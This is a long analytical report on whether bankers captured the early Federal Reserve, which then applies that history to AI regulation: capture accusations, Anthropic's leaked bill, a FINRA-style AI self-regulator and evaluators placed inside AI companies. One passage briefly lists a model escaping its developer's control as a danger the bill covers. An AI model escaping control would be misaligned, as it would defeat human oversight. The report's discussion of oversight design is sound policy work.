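Bankers could have gained control of the Federal Reserve after it opened, whatever they had wanted in 1913. The Act was vague about whether the Board or the Reserve Banks should lead, so much depended on who took the first posts. In the Cato Institute paper, Selgin argues that Wall Street "captured" the system through those appointments and ended up with more power over American finance than before. Congress reorganized the Federal Reserve in 1935 and has changed it many times since, so claims that it is captured today need separate evidence.

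### The first appointments

In 1914 President Wilson put Paul Warburg on the Board, along with Frederic Delano, a railroad executive and former director of the National Citizens' League. That October the directors of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York chose Benjamin Strong as governor, the title that heads of Reserve Banks then held. Strong had been president of Bankers Trust, according to Federal Reserve History's *Benjamin Strong Jr*. Within a year of the Act, Warburg and Strong, who had both worked on the Aldrich Plan, held important posts in the system that Democrats had created in its place.

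Wilson's other appointees were Charles Hamlin, a Boston lawyer who had served in the Treasury; Adolph Miller, an economist; and W. P. G. Harding, a banker from Alabama. Only Warburg came from Wall Street, and he left in 1918, when his German birth had become a political problem. Few Americans understood central banking in 1914, and many of those who did had supported the Aldrich Plan, so Wilson would have had trouble finding experts who had opposed it.

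### How New York came to lead

The Board did not lead the system at first. The San Francisco Fed (2011) describes the Board's early role in monetary policy as largely supervisory. Hamlin told senators that each Reserve Bank "essentially is a central bank with autonomy of its own."

New York gained most from this autonomy. In the early 1920s the Reserve Banks learned that they could influence credit by trading government bonds. When a Reserve Bank buys a $1 million bond, it pays by adding $1 million to a commercial bank's reserve account, and that bank can then lend more. When it sells a bond, reserves shrink. The main bond market was in New York, and in May 1922 the Reserve Banks formed a committee of governors under Strong to coordinate their purchases. Smaller Reserve Banks liked the arrangement because the pooled earnings helped them pay dividends to their members. The Board resented the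 arrangement, and in March 1923 it replaced the committee with one under its own supervision, made up of the same governors.

Benjamin Strong dominated the Federal Reserve System until his death in 1928, according to *Benjamin Strong, the Federal Reserve, and the Limits to Interwar American Nationalism* (Roberts, 2000). He was fiercely pro-Ally in the First World War and pushed for policies that helped the Allies borrow in the United States. J. P. Morgan and Co., with which he had close ties, arranged many of those loans. His policy therefore helped his friends' business, but it also followed from his convictions, and either motive would have led to the same loans.

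Strong's policy in the 1920s fits the capture theory badly. *The Rules Versus Discretion Debate Over Early Stabilization Policy*, a Richmond Fed article, explains that he used bond trading to offset the gold then flowing into the country and keep bank reserves stable. Otherwise, the gold would have let banks lend more. Rothbard thought bankers had wanted a central bank so that they could all expand together, but Strong, who ran the New York Fed, was restraining their expansion.

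### Why state banks stayed out

By April 2, 1914, 7,471 national banks had applied to join and only 15 had chosen to give up their charters instead, according to a New York Fed history. State banks did not have to join, and nearly all stayed out. *Liquidity Risk, Bank Networks, and the Value of Joining the Federal Reserve* (Calomiris, Jaremski and colleagues, 2015) reports that only 37 of more than 8,500 had joined by the end of 1916. The number of state member banks grew to 1,486 by 1920, but after ten years under 8 percent of state banks were members.

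Joining the Federal Reserve System was expensive. Reserves held at a Reserve Bank earned nothing, while correspondent banks in New York or Chicago paid about 2 percent, so a bank that moved $10,000 gave up about $200 a year. Some states did not count money at a Reserve Bank toward the reserve their own laws required, so a member there would have needed two reserves. In 1914 only 20 states had laws that let their banks join without substantial costs.

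Banks lost little by staying out of the Federal Reserve System. A nonmember could pass its loans to a member correspondent bank, which could borrow against them at the Reserve Bank. Correspondents had good reason to encourage this, and some urged their customer banks not to join. Calomiris and Jaremski (2022), in *Why Join the Fed?*, compared state rules with the features of individual banks as predictors of membership. Both mattered, but the better predictor was how much a bank or its customers stood to gain from Reserve Bank loans.

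The first state banks to join were mostly large city banks that held deposits for other banks and could attract more by offering them indirect access to the Federal Reserve. This supports part of Selgin's case, because the system made big banks more useful as correspondents. But the Board was trying to recruit the small banks, which would have needed correspondents less if they had joined. The big banks benefited because state banks had enough political strength in 1913 to keep their membership voluntary.

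Selgin also shows that New York's national banks held almost $200 million more of other banks' money in 1926 than just before the system opened, a rise of about 31 percent on the $641 million that Westerfield gives for October 1913. Consumer prices rose by nearly 80 percent over the same years, so the balances lost purchasing power. Selgin's stronger evidence is that the six largest banks' share of these balances rose from 65 percent to almost 78 percent.

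### The quarrel over checks

Before 1914 many country banks did not pay checks in full when they arrived by mail. A bank might send $999 for a $1,000 check and keep the dollar, which bankers called an exchange charge. According to *Member Bank Clearings And Collections*, the Board thought that Reserve Banks were supposed to take over most of the collection work of correspondent banks under the Act. In July 1916 the Reserve Banks began to accept checks at face value on all member banks and on any nonmember bank from which they could collect the full amount.

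Country banks fought this policy for years, some of them in court. In 1921 the Supreme Court allowed a group of Georgia banks to pursue a suit against the Atlanta Reserve Bank. The banks accused it of planning to save up their checks and demand cash for all of them at once to force the banks to give in. In 1923 the Court upheld a North Carolina law that protected exchange charges.

The Federal Reserve's par collection policy deprived country banks of fees and city banks of collection work, while merchants who received checks in the mail gained. Neither group of banks would probably have chosen this policy if it had controlled the system.

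### Dollars for world trade

Warburg got the market in dollar-denominated bills that he had wanted. According to another New York Fed history, the Reserve Banks bought bills primarily to create and support a market that could compete with London's. By the end of 1929, American banks had more than $1.7 billion of accepted bills outstanding, up from almost none in 1913.

The economists Barry Eichengreen and Marc Flandreau date the dollar's rise in trade finance to the First World War and the years just after it. They give part of the credit to the Federal Reserve, which bought bills when private investors were scarce. The war also helped by disrupting London's business and making the United States a major lender.

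A few large banks earned most of the commissions, as Broz's theory predicts. American importers and exporters also gained a new source of credit, and the main loser was London. The public may have paid a small hidden subsidy, because Reserve Banks that bid up the price of bills earned less on them and had less profit to pass on to the Treasury.

### War, inflation and the panics of 1930 to 1933

The Treasury had more control than Wall Street over the Federal Reserve's largest early decisions. After the United States entered the war in 1917, the Reserve Banks lent at low rates against war bonds so that banks and their customers could buy more of them. The money supply grew by 75 percent between 1916 and 1920, and prices nearly doubled. In November 1919 the Federal Reserve began to tighten credit in earnest. Wholesale prices fell by almost 37 percent between January 1920 and July 1921, which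 was ruinous for farmers who had borrowed at the peak.

The system did ease the autumn squeeze. Calomiris and colleagues cite research showing that interest rates varied less with the seasons after 1914, while lending varied more. Selgin credits the improvement before 1917 to wartime gold, but accepts that the Federal Reserve could fully meet the autumn demand for cash after Congress relaxed the rules on backing notes in June 1917.

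The Federal Reserve failed to stop bank panics. Runs spread through the South and Midwest in the autumn of 1930, and in December the Bank of United States, a large New York bank, closed after other banks in the city declined to rescue it. A second wave of runs began in the spring of 1931 and a third in early 1933. An essay from the Hoover Institution blames the Federal Reserve for letting banks fail for lack of cash and for raising its lending rate sharply after Britain left the gold standard in September 1931. The money supply fell by a third, and on March 4, 1933, the Reserve Banks themselves closed. When banks reopened later that month, about 15,000 of the country's 25,000 commercial banks remained.

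The Reserve Banks bought bonds on a large scale in the spring of 1932 and stopped that summer. In 1984, Gerald Epstein and Thomas Ferguson proposed capture as the explanation. They argued that the purchases had pushed down interest rates and cut the income of banks that held short-term government debt, so bankers pressed for the purchases to end. Philip Coelho and G. J. Santoni disputed this in 1991. Banks also stood to lose a great deal from a longer depression, through bad loans and withdrawals by frightened depositors.

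Friedman and Schwartz blamed a loss of leadership. After Strong died, control passed from New York to a committee of Reserve Bank governors who could not agree to act. If they are right, the system did worse once New York had less power over it.

Letting small banks stay out also did damage. Calomiris and colleagues cite a study by Kris Mitchener and Gary Richardson that found nonmembers' withdrawals from member banks made the panics worse. But they doubt that universal membership and bolder policy together would have prevented the waves of failures, because the shocks were so much larger than before 1914.

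| Result, 1914 to 1935 | Large New York banks | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Lower reserve requirements | Gained, as theirs fell from 25 to 13 percent of demand deposits by 1917 | Other member banks gained too |
| Few state banks joined | Kept them as customers | Nonmembers earned interest and could still get Reserve Bank loans indirectly |
| Checks at face value | Lost collection work | Country banks lost fees and merchants gained |
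| Market in dollar bills | Gained commissions | Traders gained credit and London lost business |
| War finance | Gained from lending to the Allies | The Treasury borrowed cheaply, and holders of cash lost to inflation |
| Panics of 1930 to 1933 | Mostly survived, with heavy losses | Thousands of smaller banks failed |

Big banks gained from several, but not all, of these results, and nobody has shown that the banks caused the worst one.

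Congress reorganized the system in the Banking Act of 1935. Marriner Eccles, who then led the Board, wanted its leaders to serve at the president's discretion, but Congress refused. *How Congress Designed the Federal Reserve to Be Independent of Presidential Control* (Richardson and Wilcox 2025) attributes the system's independence over monetary policy mainly to this refusal. The Act removed the Treasury secretary and the Comptroller from the Board and gave its seven members fourteen-year terms, one ending every two years. Frank Vanderlip had proposed the same terms in October 1913.

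### Bankers on Reserve Bank boards today

Member banks still elect six of each Reserve Bank's nine directors, and three of the six represent the banks. This arrangement looked bad after 2008, when the Federal Reserve lent enormous sums to financial firms. Jamie Dimon, head of JPMorgan Chase, sat on the New York Fed's board while his bank took part in several emergency programs, as American Banker's *GAO Fears Conflicts of Interest at Fed* recounts.

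In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress ordered its watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to review how the Reserve Banks chose their directors and handled conflicts of interest. The resulting report, *Federal Reserve Bank Governance* (2011), found that directors of all three classes, including those who were supposed to represent the public, could have ties to the financial industry. Many firms with links to directors had used the emergency programs. But the GAO found no evidence that the boards had taken part directly in deciding which firms could borrow or on what terms.

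Senator Bernie Sanders (2011), in *The Sanders Report on the GAO Audit on Major Conflicts of Interest*, compared the American rules with stricter ones abroad. He argued that the foreign restrictions would have kept Dimon off the New York board, along with Stephen Friedman, a Goldman Sachs director who chaired it. Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, stressed that the GAO had found no special treatment for directors' firms. That finding answers the charge of direct favors but leaves open whether directors had influence through the officials they chose.

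Until 2010, all nine directors chose the Reserve Bank's president, who ran its lending and helped oversee local banks. Dodd-Frank took that vote away from the three directors who represent banks. They can still give their opinion of a candidate, as any outside banker can.

They also have an indirect route through the three public directors, whom the Board appoints and who help to choose the president. *The Board Can Strengthen Its Processes for Selecting Certain Federal Reserve Bank*, a September 2026 report by the system's inspector general, found that 9 of the 12 Reserve Banks involved bankers' directors in recruiting these public directors or approving their nominations. It warned that this "may give member banks undue influence" over the whole board. The Board agreed to reconsider the practice but doesn't expect to have a proposal ready before 2027.

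The economists Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura studied banks' applications to the Treasury program that bought shares in banks during the 2008 crisis. Among applicants of similar size and condition, those with an executive on a Reserve Bank board were more likely to get money. This may be because the boards attract executives from respected banks, which officials know better and have good reason to trust. In later work, however, Duchin and Sosyura found that the government's investments in banks with political connections did worse than its other investments. This weakens that explanation, although they counted other kinds of connection besides board seats, and the Treasury made the final decisions.

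In *The Logic and Limits of the Federal Reserve Act*, Lev Menand explains the rescues without relying on capture. He argues that Congress built the Federal Reserve to manage chartered banks, which create most of the country's money. Other firms now issue substitutes for bank money without a charter, and the Federal Reserve's ordinary tools work poorly on them. When those firms were failing, the Federal Reserve lent $30 billion to support Bear Stearns and committed $123 billion to the insurer AIG. On this account the law was out of date, though the financial firms that had grown up outside the banking rules had good reason to want it left unchanged.

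### The Goldman Sachs recordings

Capture might be easier to see in bank supervision, where examiners work with the same firms for years. Carmen Segarra, an examiner on the New York Fed team that supervised Goldman Sachs, concluded that the firm lacked an adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She says her superiors pressed her to change this finding. The New York Fed dismissed her in 2012. In September 2014 the news organization ProPublica and the radio program *This American Life* published parts of about 46 hours of her secret recordings.

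In one recording, a senior supervisor calls a Goldman deal with the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady", but the team challenges the firm only mildly. The New York Fed denied that it had dismissed Segarra for her findings. A court had already thrown out her lawsuit on a point of law, without deciding whether the supervision was too soft. An earlier internal review that the New York Fed commissioned from the finance professor David Beim in 2009 also described a culture of deference to banks.

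The recordings fit Bernstein's account of regulators who come to value calm relations with an industry. They are much weaker evidence that Goldman caused the deference, which the Carpenter and Moss test requires. Examiners depend on a bank for information and may avoid quarrels to keep receiving it. The recordings also cover only one team for a few months.

Two statistical studies from 2014 cover far more examiners, and neither supports the common suspicion that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of a job. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi traced careers in banking regulation through résumés posted online. They found that departures rose when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what we would expect if examiners were trading leniency for jobs at banks. The economists concluded that banks were probably hiring people who understood difficult rules. But a bank in trouble might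 also hire a former examiner for personal connections, and the people who post résumés may not be typical.

The second study, by Sumit Agarwal with the same three economists, relied on a rule that had federal and state examiners take turns inspecting the same state-chartered banks. Because the schedule was fixed in advance, neither side could choose the easier banks. Federal examiners, from the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners' leniency did not seem to come from hopes of a job in banking. This is good evidence that federal supervisors were less deferential than state supervisors, but most of the banks were small, so the finding may not apply to large banks such as Goldman Sachs, which can afford better lawyers.

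### Control by politicians

A central bank can also serve a president at the public's expense, for example by keeping interest rates too low before an election. Gary Richardson (2026) defines an independent Federal Reserve as one that pursues the public interest as Congress defines it, free from pressure by politicians and bankers. Most disputes over the Fed's independence since 2025 have been about pressure from politicians.

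In February 2025 President Trump issued an executive order to bring the Federal Reserve's bank regulation, but not its monetary policy, under White House oversight. Daniel Tarullo (2025), a former member of the Board, calls this split unworkable. The president can enforce such an order only by threatening to remove governors, and a governor who fears removal over bank rules will also be more careful when voting on interest rates.

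In August 2025 Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor appointed by President Biden, over an accusation that she had committed mortgage fraud in 2021. Cook denies it, and prosecutors have not charged her. Trump had repeatedly demanded lower interest rates, and Cook says the real issue was that she refused to give in to political pressure. The Justice Department also tried to investigate Jerome Powell, then the chair, over his testimony about a building renovation, but a judge threw out its subpoenas and the case was dropped.

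On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that presidents may fire the heads of most independent agencies at will, overturning a 1935 precedent, but it made an exception for the Federal Reserve. Sherman (2026) reported in *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* that the justices voted 5 to 4 to let Cook stay while her lawsuit continues. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the administration's position would reduce protection against removal without cause to "little more than at-will employment." But according to a footnote, Trump could try again to fire her if he gave her notice and a chance to respond.

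In October the White House set up a committee to investigate Cook and scheduled a hearing for November 5. Her lawyers called the committee "demonstrably biased" and said she could not attend before the Federal Reserve's meeting on December 8 and 9 (Rugaber, *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*, 2026). A committee member then said the hearing had moved to December (The Dispute Index, *White House committee on firing Fed Governor Lisa Cook*, 2026). Her lawyer has also said that she has no legal obligation to appear and will not take part unless the process changes.

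Even if Trump removes Cook, replacing her with an ally will be hard. Democrats won the Senate in November 2026, and according to *Trump can't pack the Fed board with allies now* (Irwin, 2026), they will probably block nominees who seem too close to the White House. Powell has also stayed on the Board as an ordinary governor under the new chair, Kevin Warsh.

Business has mostly taken the Federal Reserve's side. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) told the Supreme Court that Congress had designed the system to insulate monetary policy from politicians. This support could mean that business likes the regulator it has, but companies also suffer from inflation and sudden changes in interest rates, so they would have reason to defend an independent central bank even if they had no special influence over it.

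### Do later events reveal the motives of 1913?

Stigler's advice to infer a law's purpose from its effects works badly for the Federal Reserve Act, because many of the effects had other causes, above all the First World War. New York also kept its bankers' balances partly because small banks refused to join the System, although the Act's drafters had hoped they would.

Later events are better evidence of earlier motives when they involve the same people. Warburg had campaigned for a market in dollar bills, and Strong had helped revise a plan that would have created one. Both men promoted that market once in office. This makes it more likely that they had meant what they said about rivaling London, but it is little evidence of what Hepburn, Reynolds or the country bankers wanted.

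The modern cases provide no evidence about 1913. Dimon's seat came from the original Act, but the men who fought over that Act were arguing about who would run a lender to commercial banks. They could not have known that the system would one day supervise Goldman Sachs or rescue an insurance company. If examiners in New York did become too deferential, that could have happened just as easily at an agency every banker had opposed.

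## What does 1913 teach about regulating AI?

The heads of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) companies are asking the United States government to regulate them, and their opponents call this regulatory capture. Bankers also asked for a regulator before 1913, and historians have studied their drafts, letters and votes. The comparison is useful, but critics of the AI companies use "capture" for two different complaints.

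### Shutting out rivals or binding too little

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a federal agency should license the most powerful AI models. Critics including the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI scientist Yann LeCun accused the big companies of wanting rules that would keep out smaller competitors. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has warned that industry could steer AI safety regulation to its own advantage.

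In 2024, researchers interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. The experts mostly feared instead that industry influence would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules that served some public goals and neglected others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems politicians discuss. The interviews recorded opinions, so they do not prove that anyone had captured AI policy. They also predate the much stricter limits that some companies now propose.

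In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow the improvement of its models. He acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic's support for regulation had already led to accusations of capture. Altman agreed with the essay within hours, and the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House later that month.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the companies spoke out again on November 30. Amodei now proposed a law with mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and outside evaluators inside AI companies. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman asked for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Congress had not passed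 a new law by then.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because it would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb." If audits cost $20 million a year, for example, they would take 0.1 percent of revenue at a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 40 percent at one with $50 million. Sacks added that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

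Safety advocates had made the other complaint in October, when Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department could block a model only if it persuaded a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would check the models, but AI companies could pay them, as long as payment did not depend on the result.

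The journalist Shakeel Hashim called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that evaluators could certify themselves. The lawyer Charlie Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." The draft would also override some state laws, and Hashim argued that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now.

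Whether he is right depends on what the government can do now. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed Anthropic's newest models under export controls, and the company had to switch them off. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, report that the government lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. The draft bill would apparently have ruled out such orders and in that respect weakened the government, but an improvised order under an export law is a poor substitute for a working regulator.

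Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He added that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law, in a statement reprinted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei's November proposals went further than the October draft.

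Sacks thinks the rules would be too burdensome for small companies, and Hashim thinks they would be too weak for large ones. A law could have both faults, for example if it required expensive paperwork that prevented no disasters. Congress could address Sacks's concern by exempting small companies, and Hashim's by licensing the evaluators and making it easier to stop a model.

Congress faced both complaints in 1913. Bankers objected to the cost of membership, and the final Act reduced it. Progressives objected to a system run by banks, and President Wilson refused to give the banks seats on the Board. Neither concession helped settle the other complaint.

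Hashim also thinks that Anthropic wanted protection from an unpredictable executive branch. Bankers had a similar motive in June 1913, when they rallied behind Carter Glass's bill because the Treasury secretary had proposed something they liked much less. An industry in that position may sincerely want a law and also want it to restrain the government as much as the industry itself.

### How much does a company's support reveal?

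It is tempting to judge a bill by who asks for it. An example with invented numbers shows why this works badly.

Suppose Congress considers 100 bills to regulate an industry. Twenty are captured, meaning they would serve the industry at the public's expense, and the other 80 are sound. The leading companies support 90 percent of the captured bills because they would profit from them. They also support 60 percent of the sound bills, because a sound bill can bind their competitors, head off a harsher law or prevent disasters that would hurt them.

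The companies therefore support 18 captured bills and 48 sound ones. If we know only that they support a bill, the chance that it is captured is 18 in 66, or 27 percent. Before we knew that, it was 20 percent, so their support is very weak evidence of capture.

Suppose this person then reads the bill and finds that it lets companies choose their own inspectors. Half of the captured bills have this clause, compared with one in eight of the sound ones. Within each group, the clause doesn't affect how likely companies are to support a bill. That leaves 9 captured bills and 6 sound ones, so the chance that this bill is captured rises to 60 percent.

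| What we know about the bill | Captured bills | Sound bills | Chance that it is captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| The leading companies support it | 18 | 48 | 27% |
| They support it, and it lets them choose their inspectors | 9 | 6 | 60% |

The answer depends heavily on how often companies support sound bills. If they supported only 10 percent of sound bills, they would back 8 of them and 18 captured ones, and their support alone would raise the chance that a bill is captured to 69 percent. People who distrust every request from industry are in effect assuming a rate about this low.

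A. Barton Hepburn of the Chase National Bank helped save the 1913 bill although it threatened his bank's business with other banks. If Broz is right that the New York banks needed a more stable banking system to make the dollar an international currency, then even a selfish motive can lead an industry to support a law that helps the public. But we can't tell from one law how often this happens, and AI executives may not act as bankers did.

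Support for regulation in general is even weaker evidence of what an industry would accept than support for a bill. In 1913 the American Bankers Association promised to support "proper legislation" while it condemned the bill before Congress. An AI company can also call for regulation without committing itself to anything, as long as nobody has written down what the law would require. Anthropic's leaked draft is therefore better evidence of what the company would accept than a general call for rules.

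Leaders of the AI industry disagree with one another about regulation, though critics sometimes treat the industry as a single interest. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite a report that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea, yet Sacks's argument would lead us to expect a company as large as Meta to favor costly rules. As with the bankers, we need to know which companies want which provisions.

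### Who in the AI debate cites the Federal Reserve Act?

Few writers on AI regulation mention the Act, and those who do mostly discuss political independence. *When Will AI Agents Get Their Wagner Act?*, a post on a personal blog, cites the Federal Reserve's founding in 1913 and notes that it gained formal independence from the Treasury only in 1951. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, suggests that AI companies could set up independent safety teams modeled on agencies such as the Federal Reserve, which has its own income and governors with 14-year terms. Those terms date from 1935, not from the original Act.

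The Washington Examiner's *From the Fed to Dodd-Frank, a legacy of corporate liberalism* connects the 1913 Act to capture, claiming that bankers "soon learned how to manipulate this agency themselves." However, the article is about the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 banking law, not AI.

Most writers who compare AI with finance look to later regulators. Gruver (2026), in *FDR's lesson for AI regulation*, compares today's AI industry with the finance industry of the 1930s. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, draws on financial crises and the securities industry's self-regulation. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) uses the airline industry as its example, noting that the Civil Aeronautics Board approved no new major carrier in 40 years. None of the proposals below is based on the 1913 Act, so the lessons from 1913 that follow are this report's inferences from the history.

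### A self-regulatory organization for AI

A self-regulatory organization is an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members under government supervision. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees more than 3,000 American firms that trade securities. The firms must join and fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves its rules and can change them.

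In April, Thomas (2026) proposed a similar body for AI in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. Thomas argues that competition discourages safety, because a company that spends longer on testing releases its models later and loses customers. If every company had to follow the same rules, none would lose by being careful. The proposed law would also protect companies that agreed on safety rules from antitrust suits.

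Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own version in July, and Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised it. According to Fortune (2026), Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for such a body under the SEC.

The history of the New York Clearing House supports Thomas's case for mandatory membership. Its members could leave, and seventeen trust companies left when it asked them to hold larger reserves, a few years before the panic of 1907 hit them. Nearly every large AI company now belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary body that coordinates work on risk, but its members can leave too.

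In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Framework* (2026), Steele accepts self-regulation only as a minor part of a wider set of public rules, and warns against a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, sees little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the SEC behind it. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) supports a version of FINRA for AI, although the newspaper had published an argument for abolishing FINRA a year earlier.

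Kevin Frazier makes a different objection in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Cato Institute, 2026), which is that private securities regulators have gradually lost their independence. In 1934 Congress left the stock exchanges to govern themselves, partly because lawmakers thought direct supervision was impractical, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*. William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, compared the government's power to a loaded shotgun behind the door. In 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to review and rewrite the exchanges' rules.

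The Constitution also generally bars Congress from giving coercive power to a private body without public control. In a case brought by Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court concluded in 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Frazier argues that close supervision brings back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid, while loose supervision leaves public power in private hands.

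The Aldrich Plan was closer to self-regulation than any of these designs, because banks would have chosen most of the directors of the National Reserve Association. The Federal Reserve Act, which put a public Board above Reserve Banks owned by their member banks, looks more like FINRA under the SEC. But the Act was vague about whether the Board or the Reserve Banks were in charge, and after the bank failures of the early 1930s Congress gave the Board a majority on the committee that trades government bonds.

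Banking and securities regulation both moved toward Washington after private or regional control had disappointed people. These are only two cases, both from finance, but they suggest that Congress should decide by statute, before a crisis, who has final authority over stopping a model. Thomas and Frazier both offer answers. In Thomas (2026), *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, the supervising agency can demand a rule by a deadline and write its own if the industry's answer is inadequate. Frazier wants a federal agency to make or promptly review any decision that would keep a company out of the market.

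Frazier would also replace the single body with several small ones, each under an existing agency. One might deal with cyberattacks and another with biological risks, and evaluators would compete to develop better tests. Banking history is a reason for caution, because before 1913 banks could choose between national and state charters, and New York's state-chartered trust companies held far less cash than the city's national banks. Frazier foresees this danger and proposes a common federal minimum, which American banking lacked.

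### Who sits on the board

Thomas first proposed giving every member company a board seat, alongside independent directors. In the later article, Thomas prefers to let the companies elect a smaller number of industry governors. Independent governors would outnumber them by two or three, as they do at FINRA, which has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

An AI organization could elect its governors by the method in the Federal Reserve Act, under which member banks vote in three groups by size. If the organization had 12 members in three groups of four, and each group elected one governor, the four largest companies would choose one of the three, however much money they had. The Act also gave seats on Reserve Bank boards to people from outside banking, and an AI board could likewise reserve seats for hospitals, software firms and others that depend on AI models.

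Thomas's method for choosing the independent governors is riskier. A candidate would need the support of majorities of both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones. With ten industry governors, any five could block a candidate. Thomas wants independent governors whom the industry respects, and would also let the supervising agency veto candidates. But the Federal Reserve's inspector general warned this year about a weaker form of the same power, bankers' role in choosing the Reserve Banks' public directors.

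However, keeping the industry off a board does not keep out its influence. Wilson refused to reserve seats for bankers but then appointed one, Paul Warburg, partly because few other people understood central banking. AI regulators will also have difficulty finding experts outside the industry. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, and wants companies to lend staff to the committees that draft the rules. An AI law could copy the 1913 Act's rules that barred Board members from owning bank shares or moving straight to a job with a member bank, although such rules might discourage some qualified people.

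Thomas also argues that a private organization's board would be safer from politics than a government agency's leaders, now that presidents may fire the heads of most independent agencies at will. The early history of the Federal Reserve supports this argument, because the Treasury secretary sat on its Board and the Treasury strongly influenced its policy during the First World War.

### Thresholds that spare small companies

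A threshold could answer Sacks's complaint about fixed costs. Thomas would start by covering any company with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps. Only a handful of models on the market reach this figure. Thomas eventually wants to replace it with a test of what a model can do, since it measures only how much computing went into training. Anthropic has proposed financial thresholds instead.

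Thomas thinks rules at this level would do little to protect established companies, because training such a model already costs billions of dollars and compliance would add comparatively little. This is a good reply to Sacks for the most advanced models, but it doesn't cover the small custom models he mentioned, which would escape the rules only if Congress wrote a threshold and kept it high.

Whoever sets the threshold decides who pays and who votes. Thomas would therefore have the supervising agency set it, since the established companies would have an interest in drawing the line in their own favor. A California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 took a similar approach. According to *Historical Lessons for AI Regulation* (2026), the bill would have let a state Board of Frontier Models decide, within limits set by the law, which models the rules covered.

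In 1913 Congress used a bank's charter to decide whether it had to join the Federal Reserve System, and withdrawals by the state banks that stayed out made the panics of the early 1930s worse. The lesson for AI is to base the threshold on danger, not on a company's legal form or size. The amount of computing behind a model is a better guide to danger than a charter was, but still a rough one. As VandeHei and Allen point out, safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those anyone can download and alter. Thomas would make companies that offer such models to customers answer to the supervising agency without giving them a vote.

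The banking comparison is weaker for small companies that use AI only in their own products. Small banks endangered others because they kept their reserves in the same few places and withdrew them at the same time. A small AI company has no such connection to its competitors, so an exemption for it may do much less harm.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's proposed law would place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic has already let some in voluntarily. In October 2026 it announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to resident bank examiners, the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

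The main difference is legal. A bank cannot send its examiners away, and their agency can order it to change its behavior. METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation and can only report what they find. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the arrangement as a voluntary first step toward a legal requirement, so the comparison would fit better if Congress enacted one.

Legal power has not always made examiners tough, as Carmen Segarra's recordings of the New York Fed team that supervised Goldman Sachs suggest. METR's staff could feel even more pressure to avoid conflict with Anthropic, which could end the arrangement.

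Bank examiners' reports are normally confidential, and the public learned about the Goldman Sachs examinations from Segarra's tapes. Evaluators who publish their findings are easier to check. If METR can publish what it finds, other researchers can notice when it has been too gentle, although redactions could hide the most important details.

Rotating inspectors might help too. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues could tell that state bank examiners were more lenient than federal ones because the two took turns at the same banks. Two teams that took turns inspecting an AI company would expose similar differences. Anthropic's leaked draft would instead have relied on evaluators that the companies could choose and pay, which gives evaluators a commercial reason to be lenient. The draft did require evaluators to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

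Inspection can also fail because the rules it enforces are bad. The Comptroller of the Currency supervised national banks through every panic from 1873 to 1907, but could not make up for flaws in the banking laws. AI evaluators would need sound rules to enforce and an agency able to act on their warnings.

### Where the comparison fails

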